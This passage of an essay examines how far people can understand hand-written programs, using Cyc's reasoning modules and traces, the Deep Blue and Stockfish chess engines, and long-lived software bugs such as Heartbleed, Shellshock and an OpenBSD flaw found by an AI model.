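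Lenat's solution was to keep the knowledge in two forms. The CycL version, which he called the epistemological level, defines the content of Cyc's knowledge base. The heuristic level contains the same knowledge in forms that suit fast computation. According to Liu, a component called the Canonicalizer translates between them, and the translation can change a statement's structure. For example, if someone asserts that there is a date on which Socrates died, the internal version uses a function that returns a person's date of death, so that Cyc can refer to the date when a user asks for it.

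Reasoning modules, each written for one kind of problem, work on the internal forms. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. The one that handles the question about Austin keeps a table of every pair of places where one is inside the other, directly or through other places, so it finds the answer in one step. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations.

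When a question comes in, each module estimates how long it will take to work on it, and the most efficient one that can make progress goes first. Cyc interrupts any module that exceeds its estimate. A module posts its result where the others can use it, which may leave an easier question for one of them. This repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time. Liu found a 2007 report that described 1,097 of these modules, with four "tacticians" and one "strategist" above them to choose which to run.

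Unlike the choice of rules in OPS, Cyc's choice of modules depends partly on estimates of running time, which readers cannot find in the assertions. Users could adjust more than 150 settings, such as the time limit and the maximum number of steps. Cycorp eventually found that six combinations of settings could answer almost all the queries it tested.

If no module could help, Cyc was supposed to fall back on a general theorem prover, a program that works directly on statements in logic and can in principle handle any of them. Lenat and Marcus describe it as always ready to try. In a footnote, however, Lenat writes that the team noticed over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, then looked further back and found that this had been happening for decades. "So, about one decade ago, we quietly turned the general theorem prover off," he writes. The only effect was that Cyc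 sometimes ran a bit faster.

For decades, Cyc's theorem prover answered practically nothing, although it was the part of the program closest to the simple picture of Cyc as one logical engine drawing conclusions from readable statements. This finding is the most revealing thing anyone at Cycorp published about how well its staff understood the program. The team learned it by tallying the outcomes of queries. They could read all of the prover's code, but the code doesn't show how long it will take to run on millions of assertions.

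Most of the useful shortcuts came from people. When Cyc got the right answers in a new field but took too long, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a long route. This often led to a new module, sometimes with its own notation. Cyc's traces therefore helped its makers improve it, as R1's had helped McDermott, but the new modules moved some of the work out of the part of Cyc that outsiders could follow.

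| Part of the process | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Assertions and contexts | Cycorp's staff and some partners; the public could read a subset, OpenCyc, from 2001 to 2017 |
| Cyc's interpretation of the question | Users, who in two known systems picked the right pieces of CycL from Cyc's suggestions |
| Internal forms and the choice of modules | Cycorp's staff; the control structure is a trade secret, according to Liu |
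| The finished argument | Users, in rather stiff English |

### The case that Cyc was transparent

Lenat and Marcus claim that even Cyc's long arguments can be inspected, because "the full step-by-step line of reasoning is always available", along with the source of the knowledge behind each step. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which gave a doctor a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist.

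Cyc can record sources because CycL allows assertions about other assertions. One of Lenat's examples in 1995 was "Most of the rules about meningitis were entered by an expert in 1975", which seems to refer to MYCIN. Cyc might also have been better than MYCIN at giving reasons, because a program with content like Cyc's could supply some of the steps missing from the tetracycline rule, such as that people can see each other's teeth and don't like them black.

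Lenat and Marcus work through a small case. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six rules of thumb:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
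- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The method is to assume that the person is not smiling and look for a contradiction. The first two rules together imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. The person saw her walk, so they know about it. She had never walked before, so it was a significant accomplishment. The person is therefore happy and smiling, which contradicts the assumption. If the user asks why, the answer is this chain of reasoning.

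A reader with no training in logic can find the weakest step, which is probably the last rule, because a parent watching through a hospital window might be crying. This is an advantage over the trained network in Transluce's demonstration, where researchers had to find out what the active positions stood for before anyone could criticise the reasoning.

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps in seconds. A person who spends ten seconds on each step can read one in about 17 minutes. Judging how far to trust its conclusion is harder. If each step relies on a rule that holds 99 percent of the time, and the exceptions are independent, all hundred steps hold only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent the figure is 90 percent. Lenat and Marcus concede that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors. The 37 and 90 percent figures are not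 the chance that Cyc is right, because a conclusion may be true even when a step fails. But a reader who approves every step separately can easily be too confident in the whole argument.

Their best practical example avoids some of this difficulty. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, researchers had a database of patients' genes and diseases, and many statistical links between the two, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain a link. In one case a mutation lay next to a gene, the gene's protein could affect a reaction, and about ten steps later the result interfered with the body's breakdown of bone, which would explain why the patient had developed osteoporosis early. Such a chain has other consequences that can be checked. This one implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look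 up in the database. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many of the chains passed such checks.

The same hospital had used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the system should find the right patients and provide a clear chain of reasoning for each choice. Liu reports Lenat's claim that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the hospital's questions were in it before the project. This is good evidence that the knowledge was reusable, but it also means that a doctor checking an answer would mostly be checking statements other people had written earlier for other purposes.

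### What the trace may leave out

Cyc prints its arguments as CycL assertions, but the modules that find the answers work on other forms of the knowledge. Liu quotes a 1991 principle from Lenat and the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, under which programmers may compile knowledge into "opaque lumps of code" to save time, as long as a readable version also exists.

Whether the readable version explains an answer depends on the module that produced it. The table of places comes from assertions about places, so after Cyc looks up Austin it can rebuild the chain through Texas and the solar system. The user sees a valid reason for the answer, though not how Cyc got it. For the chemical equation module, a person turned an expert's trick into a separate algorithm. A bug in that algorithm could make the answer wrong even if all the assertions about chemistry are correct. Lenat and Marcus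 call the trace complete and auditable, but they don't describe how it represents a step like this or how Cycorp checks that modules and assertions agree. Liu adds that some modules apparently used neural networks, in which case parts of Cyc were not hand-written.

The paper does not test its claims about transparency, for example by asking people outside the company to find planted errors in Cyc's arguments. In a 2015 passage that Liu quotes, Marcus himself wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis that it was very difficult for an outsider to determine what the project had accomplished. They complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, capacities and limitations, and that it was unclear how much of it dealt with common sense at all. The 2023 paper answers some of these complaints with a description by Cyc's founder. The footnote about the theorem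 prover suggests that he was being candid, but readers still have to take his word for it.

Cycorp made Cyc harder to check over the years. OpenCyc always lagged behind the full system, and the company withdrew it in early 2017, saying that people were confusing the fragment with Cyc. It stopped offering the research version in 2019. Liu found that most of the tutorials, vocabulary lists and manuals disappeared from the web between 2014 and 2016. He copied what he could from archives. He suspects a commercial motive, since Cycorp was then turning to paying customers.

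The premise about hand-written AGI concerns its makers, and secrecy doesn't make a program opaque to the people who write it. But secrecy does keep outsiders from learning three things that bear on the premise, namely how often Cyc's assertions are wrong, how many answers came from modules whose steps the trace compresses, and how long Cycorp's engineers took to find the cause of a bad answer. An outsider with the whole of Cyc could estimate the error rate in a couple of weeks by sampling a few thousand assertions.

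Lenat's first program, AM, had already shown that a description of a program can't replace its code. After he published English versions of AM's rules, Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that these versions were too vague for anyone to tell how the program worked. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that many of the criticisms were misreadings, but conceded that turning large pieces of code into short English phrases had left out many exceptional cases. Lenat never released the code, but Liu reports that it turned up in a backup of his files after his death.

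### What former staff have written

Two anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, say they used to work on Cyc, though their accounts are unverified. One says they spent a summer entering facts, such as that a cat has four legs, and a second summer programming. Watching Cyc work on real problems convinced them that formal logic is a poor model of human thought and that the approach was not working. The other claims to have been one of the first people hired and to have replaced the original code, when one person could still write all of it. They are kinder to the project and think that combining logic with neural networks is important, but are unsure that hand-built knowledge bases will make much difference.

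These accounts are more about whether Cyc was any good than whether its staff could understand it. But if the second account is right, one person once knew the entire program that ran on the assertions, and probably no one later knew all 1,100 modules.

Liu quotes another recollection, from someone who spent a short time at Cyc while a few botanists were entering knowledge about plants. When the botanists could not agree on how to express something in CycL, they took it to Lenat, who would think for a while, perhaps draw some diagrams, and find the right representation. This kept the knowledge base consistent in style. But a later reader could see only the representation, and would have had to ask Lenat why he chose it or hope that somebody had written the reason down.

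### How far a person could follow Cyc

A trained person could read nearly any single assertion in Cyc, but there were too many for anyone to read them all. Names such as `#$Mortal` helped, though they could suggest more to a reader than the assertions encoded, which replacing the names with meaningless symbols would reveal. Cyc's individual assertions were as readable as those in any system of its size are likely to be.

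People could trace Cyc's reasoning, which was its strongest point. It could show the rule behind each step, as MYCIN did, and also the arguments it rejected. Doubts remain about steps that a module took by a shortcut, and about whether a tired reader can judge a hundred plausible statements in a row. The evidence for the traces comes almost entirely from Lenat, but he is unlikely to have invented them, since customers could see them.

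Anyone could guess Cyc's answers to many questions without knowing anything about the program, because it was supposed to agree with common sense. Lenat and Marcus mention asking how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. Cyc's mistakes were much harder to predict. Liu repeats a report that Cyc once inferred that everybody in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everybody in its knowledge base was. On another occasion it inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. It had a correct assertion that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its shape.

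Once somebody saw the conclusion about the statue, the cause was easy to find and fix. Finding it beforehand would have meant noticing which of Cyc's many assertions about bronze would cause trouble when combined with one about statues. Cycorp had a tool that warned ontologists when a new assertion seemed to contradict existing ones, but it didn't help when an assertion was missing. Nor could any staff check all the conclusions Cyc might reach for silly ones. Lenat and Marcus write that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could yield tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps trillions of trillions.

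Each step of Cyc's main method of reasoning is logically sound, according to Lenat and Marcus, but most of the statements it starts from are only usually true, so its conclusions are supported by arguments rather than proved. Nor could anyone prove that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its assertions. Lenat deliberately gave up that guarantee for speed and a richer language, and Liu points out that no program could provide it for a language as rich as CycL. Lenat also thought it was probably impossible to make the whole knowledge base consistent, and settled for consistency within each context. To prove that Cyc would never reach a particular absurd conclusion, someone would first have had to think of that conclusion, and Cycorp mostly discovered absurd conclusions by asking Cyc questions.

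## Deep Blue and Stockfish: known rules and unforeseen moves

Cyc could draw more conclusions from its thirty million assertions than its staff could ever check. Chess programs are just as hard to predict, though there is far less to read. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, both players can see the whole board, and the program can only make legal moves.

### Searching and scoring

Most strong chess programs have two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search tries out moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. It can rarely follow a game to the end, so it stops after a while and the evaluation function scores the position it has reached. Scores are traditionally measured in pawns, so +1 means that White's position is about as good as being one pawn ahead.

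Here is an invented evaluation function with three rules.

1. Add 1.00 for each pawn by which White is ahead.
2. Add 0.25 if White has a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns).
3. Subtract 0.80 if White's king is exposed and Black still has a queen.

White has two moves to consider, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | Attack the exposed king | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 |
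| Take a pawn | Trade queens | 1.00 |
| Move the rook to an open file | Defend | 0.25 |
| Move the rook to an open file | Counterattack and lose a pawn | 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

The search assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. Taking the pawn is therefore worth 0.20 and moving the rook 0.25, so the program moves the rook.

If a programmer decides that 0.80 is a little harsh and changes it to 0.74, the position after the attack on the king scores 0.26, and the program takes the pawn. Changing a number that everybody understands by 0.06 of a pawn has reversed the program's choice, and the rest of the game may go completely differently.

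Much bigger changes can leave the program's move unchanged. If the position after the queen trade were worth 5.00, the program would still move the rook, because Black would not trade queens. So nobody can tell from rule 3 alone whether adjusting it will change a move, because that depends on the scores of the other positions the search reaches.

Searching deeper can also reverse the choice. Suppose White can answer the attack on the king by forcing a trade of queens. With the original numbers, a program that searches one move further finds this trade, scores the position at 1.00, and takes the pawn, provided the extra move of search does not raise the rook line's score.

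Programs save time by skipping lines that cannot matter. If the search has already found that the rook move is worth 0.25, and the first reply it tries to the pawn capture leads to 0.20, it can drop the capture without looking at the queen trade. Mathematicians have proved that this method, called alpha-beta search, finds the same value as a search of every line to the same depth. With 35 legal moves in each position, three moves by each side lead to about 1.8 billion final positions, and alpha-beta search needs to score only about 86,000 of them if it tries the best moves first. Strong programs also cut short lines that merely look unpromising, and the proof doesn't cover these shortcuts.

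### Eight thousand numbers

IBM's Deep Blue ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips built only to play chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by its designers, lists a complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success. Slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, show that the designers planned for this function to include every evaluation term from chess books and a term for every known weakness of computer players. They also left room to add reprogrammable hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

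The finished chip recognised about 8,000 patterns, from a certain piece on a certain square to complicated arrangements of several pieces. Each pattern had a value, and the score was essentially the sum of these values, though some changed during the search depending on which pieces remained. Campbell and colleagues count 8,150 numbers that the team could set. A person could read them all in about 23 hours at ten seconds each, the time allowed earlier for a Cyc assertion.

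The Deep Blue team chose most of the patterns and values by hand and used automatic methods in only a few places. One method looked for noisy patterns, whose contribution varied widely with the details of the position. It adjusted selected values repeatedly until they settled, and the values of noisy patterns tended to shrink. The team did not use the resulting values, because the method had relied on much simpler searches than Deep Blue's, but they redesigned parts of the evaluation in response to the results.

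Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing any of them would do. The first part is believable, since people had put nearly all the numbers there to represent something about chess. The second is true of the score of a single position, where adding 0.05 to a pattern's value adds about 0.05 whenever the pattern appears. It is much less true of the moves, as the invented example shows. The designers could read their own patterns but needed an experiment to find out which ones were behaving erratically.

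### The forty-fourth move

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. He had a winning position near the end when Deep Blue, on its forty-fourth move, moved a rook to the far end of the board, which did nothing to slow him. He pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, and the IBM team resigned. In a story broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), Campbell recalled that Deep Blue had been working on a move that would have prolonged the game as long as possible, but had switched to a completely different one at the last second.

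Campbell had already explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver for Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. He said a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it had picked one at random. The team had seen the same bug in a test game earlier in 1997 and thought they had fixed it, he said, but they had missed one case.

Kasparov could judge the machine only by its move. Boyd, of the University of Houston, recounts Silver's argument that Kasparov concluded "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence", and that this shook his confidence. He lost the second game and eventually the match.

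Later accounts have muddled the story. TIME seems to put the random move in the second game. In a 2012 Wired article about Silver's book, Klint Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admiring a refined move of "defending while ahead". Seirawan can't have meant the forty-fourth move of the first game, because Deep Blue was losing then, and he was probably talking about a move in the second. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says the team fixed the bug before the second game, and describes the idea that the bug won the match as speculation.

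Campbell's account of the cause is first-hand, and he had little reason to invent a bug in his own machine. The effect on Kasparov is much less certain, and Boyd concedes that nobody will ever fully understand it.

Whatever its effect on Kasparov, the move shows how little a surprising action reveals by itself. A strong chess program often plays moves that look odd to a grandmaster and turn out to be good, but a bug can also produce an odd-looking move. Someone who sees only the board may not be able to tell the difference. Deep Blue's makers could, because they had the code and the machine's logs, and much of the later suspicion arose because outsiders did not. Kasparov asked for the logs, but according to The Conversation, IBM released them only after retiring the machine. Analysts who studied them found that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes.

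### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, and anyone can read its code. For its first twelve years its evaluation function was hand-written, with terms for ideas familiar to chess players, such as space and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn able to stop their advance). The program could print how much each term added to a position's score, so a player who disagreed with the score could see which terms caused the disagreement.

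Stockfish's developers test almost every change on Fishtest, a system that has run on volunteers' computers since 2013. It plays the proposed version against the existing one, usually for tens of thousands of games, and the developers keep the change only if the results are statistically convincing. By 2026 Fishtest had played about ten billion games.

A Stockfish contributor didn't have to know why a change worked. A bonus for rooks on open files is easy to understand, but it might have had its exact value only because Stockfish won more games with it than with a slightly higher one. MYCIN's certainty factors were at least some doctor's opinion. The terms in Stockfish's evaluation were written by hand, but their values came partly from a process that resembled very slow training.

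Stockfish's developers had to estimate which of their own terms mattered. *SF wiki exploration*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reproduces part of the project's documentation, which refers to a spreadsheet of how much playing strength each term added and includes a warning that the estimates may be out of date.

When Stockfish 11 came out in January 2020, the Stockfish team estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor it could play the human world champion on even terms with a thousandth of his thinking time. It was the last version with only a hand-written evaluation.

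In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to Stockfish. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on the evaluations that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions, so it learned to estimate a search's score without searching. Its inputs are basic facts such as where the pieces stand, and nobody gave it a term for passed pawns. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can recalculate only part of the network. That makes it fast enough for the same alpha-beta search, although Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that Stockfish with the network examined half as many positions per second as before.

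The version with the network was much stronger anyway. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, counting draws as half. In a test of 60,000 games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, which made it about 93 points stronger. In a second test, with more processing power and more time, it was 89 points stronger. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, though other improvements contributed to that gain.

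The gap widened as the network improved. By the time the developers removed the hand-written evaluation, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation. A TalkChess forum user who ran version 16 both ways, in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, found a gap of about 295. Another user objected that the developers had by then adapted the search to the network, so it might not suit the old evaluation. The objection is reasonable, and the later figures probably exaggerate how much worse the hand-written rules were. It doesn't apply to the tests of August 2020, when the search had been developed alongside the hand-written evaluation.

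The developers deleted the old evaluation in the summer of 2023. They wrote in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* that it was probably the best of its class but unimportant to the program's strength. They had kept it for five releases in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not. The old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, and the program used it only for positions that were nearly decided, where its speed compensated for its inaccuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, Stockfish was about two Elo points weaker without it.

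Some users missed the classical evaluation. In a 2023 TalkChess thread titled *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one argued that players could learn from cases where the named terms and the network disagreed, and said that many grandmasters he knew found this useful. He also wanted to switch terms on and off to imitate weaker players. Another user replied that Stockfish's handicap setting had never worked that way.

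A Stockfish score of 1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn, but the engine's FAQ now defines it as a 50 percent chance of winning. The new definition makes the score easier to check against results, but nobody can break it down into the reasons behind it. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that another neural network, Leela, had scored.

### What nobody reads

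Even so, the hand-written versions are not predictable. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, according to Campbell and colleagues. At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. A person looking at one per second without a break would need about 700 years to get through them, and the choice of move may depend on any one of them.

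Knowing the program by heart doesn't make its moves much quicker to predict. Someone who knows all 8,150 numbers still has to find out which positions the search will reach and how they compare, and the only known reliable way to do that is to carry out the search. When many processors share the work, even running the program again may not reproduce the move, because small timing differences can change which lines the search finishes first.

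Tidier rules would have helped XCON's maintainers, and cleaning up a chess program's code would likewise make it easier to change. But even a chess program with perfectly tidy code and only three rules would be unpredictable if it searched far enough.

Even a complete proof may not help anyone understand a move. For endgames with seven or fewer pieces, computers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and recorded whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw. Stockfish can look up these results in tables called tablebases. The results are certain, unlike evaluation scores, but some of the wins take hundreds of moves, and grandmasters can't say what most of those moves are for.

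### What a reader can still inspect

A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews sums up Weizenbaum's worry as the possibility of knowing how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move against Kasparov. Defenders of hand-written systems can answer that the move had a reason and that the program could display most of it.

Along with its chosen move, a chess program reports the line of play it expects and the score at the end of that line. In the invented example, it would report that White moves the rook, Black defends, and the position is worth 0.25. A person can set up that final position, see that the score comes from rule 2, and dispute it. To find out why the program didn't take the pawn, the person can make that move on the board and let the program answer for Black. The program attacks the king, and the resulting score is 0.20.

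A person can check everything in this explanation except the claim that Black has no better defence against the rook move, because confirming that takes the whole search. The user has to trust the program on this point or test it by trying a few replies that look dangerous, since a single line of play would be enough to show that a better defence exists.

This is still much more than people can usually get from a trained network. But the expected line comes from the search, which Stockfish kept when its developers removed the hand-written evaluation. Users of the current version can still see the line, but they can no longer see why its final position gets the score it does. The closest they can get is to take a piece off the board and see how the score changes.

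The aim of a chess program can also be read in its code, which defines the winning positions, and the program will try only legal moves however long it searches. Anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would try to checkmate Kasparov, and that a recent Stockfish will beat nearly everyone, without being able to predict their moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted something like this from a safe AGI. It's easy to arrange in chess, where a few lines of code can define winning, but it's much less clear whether anyone could keep a general system's aims so separate from everything it knows.

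Even in chess, the search mostly works towards a high score, which is only a stand-in for winning. Older programs with hand-written evaluations were notorious for misjudging fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has sealed off the board and the stronger side can't break in. The program would report a large advantage and shuffle its pieces until the game was drawn. Someone who had read the evaluation rules could at least explain the mistake, since the program was adding points for extra pieces that had no way through.

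## Bugs that survived years of review in large programs

Deep Blue's moves were hard to foresee because the program searched billions of positions. Most software, such as a web server or a video player, instead carries out fixed steps that people wrote, so someone who reads the steps carefully ought to know what it will do. Anyone can read open-source code, so a popular program has thousands of possible readers. If people can understand hand-written code in practice, serious mistakes in such programs should not last long.

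In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond made the well-known claim that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He based it on watching volunteers build the operating system Linux and trying their methods on his own project, fetchmail. He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. A set of university course notes, also titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, gives the longer rule that with enough testers and fellow developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and somebody will find the fix obvious.

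The longer rule claims less than the slogan because it covers only problems that somebody has run into. If an email program loses messages, its users complain, and one of many developers may recognise the cause. But nobody complains about mistakes that have no effect in ordinary use, so they remain until someone reads the relevant lines and thinks to check for that kind of mistake.

### Heartbleed

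OpenSSL is a collection of code that other programs use to encrypt much of the traffic on the web. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote a feature for it called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that its connection to another is still working. The first computer sends a short text and a number giving the text's length, and the second must send the same text back.

A message containing the text "bird" is 23 bytes long: one byte for its type, two for the stated length of the text, four for the text and sixteen of padding. Seggelmann's code copied as many bytes into the reply as the stated length called for, without comparing that length with the size of the message. If a message contained "bird" but gave the length as 500, the reply also included whatever the computer had stored next to the text, which might include passwords.

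Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed the change, did not notice the omission, and added the code on 31 December 2011. OpenSSL released the version containing it in March 2012. In April 2014 Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the bug, and engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. By then perhaps half a million secure web servers were running the faulty code.

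The repair, by Adam Langley and Bodo Möller of Google, adds 1, 2, the stated length and 16, and ignores the message if the total is more than the number of bytes received. For the false message about the bird, the total is 519, but only 23 bytes arrived. The code calls the stated length "payload". This is a mild case of what McDermott complained about in AI programs, since the name suggests the text itself, or at least its true size, when the number is only the sender's claim. There is no evidence that the name misled Henson, but a reviewer who saw "claimed length" would have had more reason to ask whether anyone had checked it.

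Raymond's defenders can answer that OpenSSL never had enough eyeballs. It received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations and very few people worked on it, although a large part of the web depended on it. On this view, Heartbleed shows that people didn't read the code, but not what they would have found if they had.

### Shellshock

Bash is a program that runs typed commands on Linux and, in 2014, on Apple's computers too. One copy of Bash can start another and pass it a function, a named group of commands. It passes the function through the environment, a list of named pieces of text that a program gives to the programs it starts. The new copy searches the list for text in the form of a function definition and runs that text as a command to create the function.

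Bash's code for importing function definitions from environment variables dates from August 1989. Its author assumed that the text of such a definition came from another copy of Bash and contained nothing else. If more commands followed the definition, the new copy of Bash ran those as well.

In 1989 this did little harm, because the text in the environment normally came from the user's own programs. Web servers came later, and some of them copied parts of a visitor's request into the environment before starting Bash, which let strangers supply text that the same lines of Bash would run. To see the danger, a reader had to know how Bash imported functions and how web servers, which were separate programs, used the environment.

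Stéphane Chazelas told Chet Ramey about the Shellshock bug in Bash on 12 September 2014, some 25 years after it first appeared. Ramey maintained Bash almost alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. The article also reports that 11 of 23 critical open-source projects surveyed had only one or two maintainers.

Shellshock was harder to repair than Heartbleed. Ramey's first patch, on 24 September, dealt with commands that followed a definition. The same day Tavis Ormandy found another kind of text that Bash mishandled, and within days researchers had reported four more related bugs. David Wheeler, an open-source contributor, compared the patching to whack-a-mole. On 25 September Florian Weimer of the software company Red Hat proposed a different repair, which gave exported functions a special prefix so that Bash no longer treated every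 entry in the environment as a possible function. By 1 October Michał Zalewski of Google, who had found two of the later bugs, had confirmed that Weimer's patch covered all six bugs.

The first patch treated the fault as a mistake in how Bash read definitions. Weimer's patch addressed the earlier decision to let Bash interpret text from anywhere in the environment. That decision is also easy to explain, but an expert who understood the reported bug did not at first fix the cause of the other bugs.

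### Mistakes that a language model found

Some open-source programs have had many more careful readers than OpenSSL or Bash. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and described old flaws the model had found in such programs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers gave copies of the model a program's code and asked for a security flaw. Each copy focused on a different file, read the code, identified a possible flaw, and ran the program to test for it.

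The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system best known for its security. Data sent from one computer to another may go missing, so since 1998 OpenBSD has allowed the receiver to report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender resends only the rest. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a report covers part or all of a gap, the sender shortens or deletes it. When a report reveals a new gap, the sender adds it to the end of the list.

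The code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but it didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, because reporting that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10. The code that added a new gap also assumed that the list still contained an old gap to attach it to. A single report could break that assumption only if its start was both at or before the beginning of the only gap and after the last byte reported so far, which seems impossible.

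But these byte numbers go back to zero when they run out, like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD decided which of two came first by taking the shorter way round. By that rule, nine on a clock comes after four and before one. So if the only gap begins at one and the last reported byte is at four, a report that starts at nine meets both conditions. OpenBSD deletes the only gap, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes. Genuine reports never start that far from the others, so the comparison had always seemed correct.

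Each of these pieces of code is readable, and a reviewer could reasonably approve any one of them. The flaw is in how they combine, as it was with the bank's four rules.

Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which plays and converts video inside many other programs. A video frame consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Its programmers filled the blank table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet", but set no upper limit on the number of slices. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg treats blank entries in the table as part of that slice. Real frames have only a few slices. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a security flaw when programmers reorganised the code in 2010, though Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a critical one.

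People had tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random files and check for crashes. Random files hardly ever contain a frame with 65,536 slices.

Carlini and colleagues put the cost of the search in OpenBSD at under 20,000 dollars for about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The model had the same source code that people had been able to read since 1998. The code therefore contained what a reader needed to find the mistake, but people had not worked it out in 27 years.

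### How many of the finds were real

Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of the bugs the model found were ten or twenty years old. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the bugs, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, and outsiders could not check their ages. Contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

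In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source programs, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6 percent to be genuine, but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical.

It is harder to establish how many of the reported flaws maintainers accepted. A message on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's own tally for 22 May, when the company had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 that had been fixed. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), maintainers had fixed only 217 by November, although Anthropic had reported thousands. A fix is good evidence that a maintainer accepted the report. An unfixed report may be wrong, or the maintainer may not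 have got to it yet, so the number of real flaws is probably well above 217.

Bruce Schneier (2026), a writer on computer security, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. He thought there was "something fishy about the data", but could not say what. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, criticized the project in more detail in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings by Anthropic, only 7,349 of them public, along with about 1,654 duplicates and another 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. It questioned how the claimed share of genuine findings could meanwhile have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 percent. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring files, had rejected 19 of the 34 published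 reports about it.

These doubts don't affect the OpenBSD flaw, which the project has patched and anyone can follow in the code, but they make it hard to say how common such old flaws are.

The finds partly support Raymond's rule, since a large number of tireless new readers did find old bugs. But the rule also needs someone to supply the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70. Torvalds complained in May 2026 that the Linux security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. When many readers find the same bugs, they help much less than Raymond's rule suggests.

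### How long bugs last and how closely people read

Famous bugs may give a misleading picture because they are famous partly for lasting so long. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) estimated the lifetimes of 549 flaws that Google had patched in Android, its Linux-based system for phones. The researchers traced each repair back to the change that had introduced the mistake. They often found more than one candidate, so they calculated a minimum and a maximum lifetime. The average minimum was 883 days and the average maximum 1,350, or about two and a half to four years. A few flaws had maximum lifetimes of over 6,000 days, longer than Android had existed, presumably because its makers had reused older code.

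Heartbleed was in the code for 27 months, about as long as an ordinary flaw by these figures. The true averages are probably higher, because the study could count only flaws that somebody had found.

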